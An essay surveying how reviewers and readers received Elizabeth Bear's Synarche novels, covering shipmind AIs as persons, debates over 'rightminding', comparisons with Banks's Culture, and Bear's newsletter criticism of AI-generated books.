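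The Synarche's own AIs in this book are easier to talk to, though not always pleasant. Yod looks after the station, a ramshackle cluster of old ships with about forty residents, and is kind and helpful. Cee runs an armed ship that also provides advanced medical care. Dakhira, the shipmind who brings Sunya there, has little use for humans and resents ferrying them when drones could do their jobs more efficiently. All of them have feelings, because emotion is supposed to be an efficient way for any mind to handle a lot of competing information, but they choose whether to show them.

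The pirates who attack and blockade the station are the Freeporter fanatics who consider AI an abomination. The station is too remote for help to arrive quickly. Salon Futura's reviewer says the pirates also hate aliens. Sunya has brought her alien wife and two children to the station.

Until now, most of the quarrels about AIs in the series have been between people who agree that AIs are persons. Haimey worries about whether Singer's limits are fair, and carol's complaint about Helen is mainly about safety. The pirates don't believe AIs are persons, so they see nobody in the Baomind to rescue and no value in a fairer contract for Singer. They make the Synarche's treatment of its AIs look generous by comparison, but a society can treat AIs far better than the pirates do and still ask too much of a shipmind.

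The pirates call AIs abominations because they see them as more than tools. They want to destroy the Baomind because they take it to be a mind of the wrong kind, which is also how they feel about Sunya's wife. If they thought the Baomind was only a machine, they would want to steal it, since an ancient computer the size of a stellar system would be worth a good deal.

Dakhira has contempt for humans and thinks that carrying Sunya across the galaxy is a waste of a good ship, but still brings her safely through the pirates' attacks. The Synarche evidently does not require its AIs to like the people they work with, or even to hide their dislike.

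## How reviewers and readers judged the picture

Dakhira, a shipmind in *The Folded Sky*, annoyed several readers, who judged the ship as they might judge a rude colleague. On Goodreads in April 2025, Peter Tillman complained that Dakhira brings only half of Sunya's files on a six-month voyage, among other mean tricks, though he also wondered why Sunya had no backup. The blogger Alexandra called the ship "very snarky" in December 2025 and enjoyed the book. Karl, another Goodreads reader, found the shipminds generally admirable, with one exception.

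Most reviewers have likewise accepted Bear's AIs as people with little argument. Their doubts are mainly about what the Synarche does to its humans.

### Colleagues and friends

In a starred review in March 2019, BookPage described a "profound connection between man and machine" at the heart of *Ancestral Night*. Deborah J. Ross made a similar observation in *Short Book Reviews* (2020), writing that Jens is estranged from her wife and daughter but has formed deep ties with her crew and her shipmind. In *Machine (SF)*, published in October 2020, Brian Clegg listed "AI-as-people" and the ships' quaint names among the pleasures of Bear's universe.

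In his review of *Machine* at SciFi Mind, John Folk-Williams writes that AIs in the Synarche may be machines made of code, but they are sentient and have the rights of synizens. He also points out that many things in the novel could be the machine of the title, including Helen's construction, Sally, the hospital, and Jens herself, who needs an exoskeleton to keep going.

Marissa Lingen welcomed *Machine* because she can never get enough science fiction in which humans and aliens are already friends and workmates. She does not mention AIs, though her remark would apply equally well to Sally and her crew. She discloses that Bear is a dear friend who gave her the book.

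A few readers valued the AIs for being unlike humans. Madeline Todd, in *Book Review Tuesday (9/8/26)* (2026), loved that the Baomind communicates by song and thought Bear was still pushing the limits of how strange an AI could be. A reader on the book-review site BookWyrm likes AIs and aliens to be more than human thoughts in different skins. To that reader's surprise, Haimey was the one who sometimes felt alien, because technology had adjusted her mind so much.

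### Comparisons with the Culture

Reviewers often compare the Synarche with Iain M. Banks's Culture. Clegg called Bear's universe one of the Culture's best successors. Terence, a Goodreads reader, gave *The Folded Sky* 6.5 out of 10 in October 2025 but still ranked the Synarche as the best future history after the Culture.

The reviewer at Kara.Reviews also thought of Banks, but noticed that Bear's society has to be careful with its resources. In her *Review of Ancestral Night*, she describes the characters debating whether "benevolent collective authoritarianism" is the best form of government. In her review of *Machine*, she says she loves the Synarche as a clever kind of utopia because it is not post-scarcity. It reminds her of *Star Trek*'s Federation in the thirty-second century, where nobody should go without, but some people do.

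Campbell made the fullest comparison in April 2022 in *SFRA Review*, the Science Fiction Research Association journal that he edits. He takes the silly ship names as a sign that Bear is reading Banks critically. Banks says the Culture's resources are effectively unlimited, and Campbell thinks he dismisses the question of how the Culture reached that point. Banks's novels are more concerned with how a utopia imposes itself on others and what becomes of people who are unhappy inside it. Bear's setting has poor backwater planets, a star drive that keeps ships from growing too large, and a hospital that has to find the money to stay open.

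Scarcity makes the AIs' position harder, though Campbell does not discuss this effect. An AI with unlimited resources can be generous to everyone, but the AIs who help run Core General had to choose between a smaller hospital and a dishonourable source of funds.

A blog review of 28 May 2026, *The Folded Sky by Elizabeth Bear (2025)*, takes the opposite view of the economy, calling the setting a post-scarcity civilisation that can fabricate anything on demand and concluding that pirates could not make a living there. Haimey's account of smuggling partly supports this, but her tug was running out of food. Gary Whitehouse, in Green Man Review's *Elizabeth Bear’s The Folded Sky*, writes that the pirates want to stop the rescue of the Baomind and to kidnap people, especially children. Fabricating goods on demand would not remove either motive.

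### The objection to altered minds

The most common serious objection to the Synarche is that it gets its harmony by changing people's brains, through what the novels call rightminding. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews says rightminding "weirds me out" and suspects she would side with the pirate Farweather more than she would like. In her review of *Machine*, she calls rightminding scary to anyone who has not had it done.

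That qualification is important because people who have been rightminded may approve of rightminding only because it worked on them. Campbell thinks Bear wants readers to notice this. He says Jens preaches the virtues of rightminding just often enough to make readers wonder how much free will is involved. Jens likes to say that humanity reached adulthood when it repaired the faults in its own psychology, which implies that Bear's readers are still children.

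*Machine* also contains some evidence against her. Campbell notes that Jens expects antisocial behaviour from the passengers of *Big Rock Candy Mountain*, who left Earth before rightminding. The only one she gets to know after he thaws shows only communal, "adult" values in a crisis, while some of her own rightminded friends deceive her. His example does not prove that the treatment is unnecessary, but Jens has clearly overestimated the difference it makes.

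In February 2025, a Goodreads reader called Tomislav raised the version of the objection most relevant to AI. He wrote that rightminding already requires a person to know when it is called for, and asked what remains of free will when a shipmind intervenes from outside. He thought the idea could easily turn dystopian. He also noted that people in *The Folded Sky* use rightminding almost entirely to hold back an emotional reaction until they have thought about it, which is hard to object to.

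Other readers complained that rightminded people are tiresome. Kat, on Goodreads in March 2025, found the relationships in *The Folded Sky* "heavily therapized", with everyone analysing everyone else to say the most politely correct thing. In September, erforscherin wrote that Sunya mentions her brain chemistry so often that she sounds like an addict. In the 2022 book club thread *Ancestral Night 2*, BarnerCobblewood had complained that Haimey seemed to know what she was supposed to feel about horrible events without feeling it. RichardAbbott suggested that Bear had flattened the narration on purpose, to match what rightminding and the court had done to her narrator.

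In a five-star StoryGraph review, qalminator defends the Synarche, arguing that it offers more freedom than the pirates do because it puts such emphasis on consent. Farweather, the only Freeporter the reviewer could judge by, has a bomb implanted in her to keep her obedient, which badly weakens her claim to be the free one. The reviewer also reports that Haimey, after absorbing the truth about her past, decides that she would make the same choices again, and that her replacement memories were themselves a choice. If so, the court's treatment of Haimey was less like her upbringing in the clade than it first appears.

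Mandelo, reviewing *Ancestral Night* in March 2019, read rightminding partly as a metaphor for education. People learn to notice a selfish first instinct and treat those around them better, which is hard work with or without an implant. Teaching differs from a direct change to the brain, though, because a teacher has to persuade the pupil, who can go on disagreeing. Another BookWyrm reader, enne, thought the novel was about this line between brainwashing people and merely adjusting a brain to get along better with others.

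Mandelo's main criticism was that Bear stated her ideas and then restated them without going deeper, and Mandelo asked for "more interrogation, less surface observation". garik16, who otherwise loved the novel, agreed that it does not do enough with the choice between the government's methods and the pirates' freedom. A BookWyrm reader attributed this to the Synarche's opponents, who seem more antisocial than committed to any coherent alternative and so mostly serve to make Haimey think.

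This criticism is stronger than the complaint that rightminding is creepy, which Bear would hardly deny. If the only people who reject the treatment are also murderers, Haimey can win the argument without a very good case. *Machine* is fairer, because the people who turn against Core General share the Synarche's ideals and think the hospital has betrayed them. Campbell reads that novel as a sustained critique of the utopian impulse, in which the danger comes from people who want purity whatever the consequences.

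Whitehouse, in Green Man Review's *Elizabeth Bear’s Machine*, is more hopeful about the same material. He sees a series about the dark places around the edges of any apparent utopia, and thinks Bear also offers ideas about how people might deal with this century's troubles.

### Bear's reply

Bear had answered some of this before *Machine* appeared. In the May 2020 issue of Locus, she said that she did not look for reviews but people tagged her in them. She said three groups hated *Ancestral Night* "a lot". One thought it was bleak dystopianism about mind control, "with cats", another thought it was utopian propaganda, and the third really disliked long, philosophical, first-person passages from a female character.

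She found this fascinating because it fit her belief that one person's utopia is another's dystopia, and her description of the book as arguing with itself about social and personal control. The opposite complaints suggest that the novel is not simple propaganda, but they don't show that its argument is good, since a muddled book might also annoy people on both sides.

Her defence of psychiatric medicine is more substantial. She said that in older fiction such as *Brave New World*, mind-altering drugs serve only to keep people obedient, and that doctors once did sedate patients who could not bear the pressures of their lives. But she thinks properly managed medication can now make people less reactive but also more forceful, and better able to fix what is wrong around them.

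A PopMatters reviewer defended the novel on similar grounds in 2019, calling the pirates "body puritans" and praising Bear for treating medication as a normal part of life.

This refutes Farweather's view that adjusted feelings are false, which would imply that anyone who takes an antidepressant has false feelings too. It is a weaker answer to Tomislav's worry about intervention from outside, and Bear has conceded elsewhere that rightminding can be used to control people.

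The philosophy bored several readers. On Worlds Without End in August 2022, spoltz reported finishing *Ancestral Night* only because a book club had chosen it. A StoryGraph reader called occlude grew tired of "socratic dialogues" about freedom and society. The Metaphorosis review on NetGalley gave the book two and a half stars and objected to asides on government and philosophy, which the reviewer found very dull despite working professionally in one of those fields.

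None of them says that a male narrator would have been more welcome, and reviewers who liked the books made similar complaints. Clegg, who gave *Machine* four stars, was frustrated when Jens spends several pages mulling things over while running for her life.

Readers who hate the series because they fear mind control are harder to find. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews loved *Ancestral Night*, and Tomislav finds rightminding the most interesting idea in the series. The May 2026 blog review comes closest to the charge of propaganda when it complains about "shrill moralizing", but that complaint is about Bear's treatment of gender and of love between species, and the review too gives four stars out of five.

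### How much of the argument is about AI

Twenty magazine and blog reviews of the three novels, published between 2019 and 2026, give a rough idea of what critics notice. Nine discuss rightminding or the tuning of brain chemistry, four mention it in passing, and seven leave it out. Only two discuss the rights of AIs. PopMatters describes the debt AIs work off and Haimey's objection to it, and Folk-Williams gives the subject a few sentences in his piece on *Machine*.

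The count is only a rough guide. Three reviewers each wrote two of the twenty reviews, all twenty are in English and easy to find online, and someone else might classify discussions and mentions differently. The count also leaves out readers on sites such as NetGalley, where one reviewer noticed that Haimey is torn about the laws governing AIs. Still, the gap between nine and two is wide enough to suggest that critics found the treatment of human minds more controversial.

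Reviewers have good reasons to write more about rightminding than about the ship AIs. Science fiction readers have met many talking ships, so a reviewer with a few hundred words will naturally focus on the less familiar idea. Readers can also ask how they would feel about rightminding themselves, as the reviewer at Kara.Reviews did when she wondered whether she could live in the Synarche. Few can imagine being in the position of an AI that owes money for its own source code.

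Even hostile reviewers rarely object to AI citizenship. More than three quarters of the roughly 760 people who rated *The Folded Sky* on Goodreads gave it four or five stars. Reactor's reviewer, quoted in *The Folded Sky by Elizabeth Bear* (2025), could hardly put it down. Those who disliked it mostly blamed Sunya, her rival Vickee or the slow plot. A Goodreads reader who called it "garbage" in October 2025 wanted the mean AIs to go away, but was much angrier about Sunya.

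This easy acceptance is not a strong endorsement of the Synarche's laws. In *The Folded Sky*, the people who deny that AIs deserve to exist are pirates whom Tillman found "cartoonishly vicious". A reader can side against them without considering Singer's debt or who should hold the copyright on his code.

### Bear on machine-generated books

Bear discussed AI-generated books in her newsletter, Throw Another Bear In The Canoe, on 10 February 2026. The issue, *In which I indulge myself in a little speculation*, is about the near future of the book trade. She is angry at scammers who use "AI slop" to flood Amazon and other shops with terrible "books" under disposable pen names. She says they need hundreds of names because anyone who buys one of these books and reads ten pages will never buy from that supposed author again. She also calls the people who promote generated books as a business model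 much bigger con artists, and says that they terrifyingly make up a third of American market value.

Her forecast is fairly cheerful. She is "reasonably certain" that the flood will send readers back to personal recommendations and to browsing in physical bookshops, though she allows that she might be wrong. Publishing has always depended on reputation, since people who liked an author's last book buy the next one. She advises people who like a book by a human author to tell a human friend, perhaps over coffee.

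Bear's criticism of AI in the newsletter does not contradict her novels. In the novels, she imagines artificial minds such as Singer and Sally, who have wishes, friends and obligations, and asks how a decent society should treat them. The newsletter is about people who use current software to sell bad books to customers who expected better. She does not discuss in it whether any existing AI is conscious or could become a person. When she insists on real people, she is contrasting them with invented authors.

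She is angry at the humans who run the business. She compares their products to the widgets that online shops sell under nonsense brand names, which she would not let children or cats play with once they stopped working. The pen names are just as disposable, since a seller can drop one as soon as readers learn to avoid it, whereas Singer and Sally have to go on working with people who know them.
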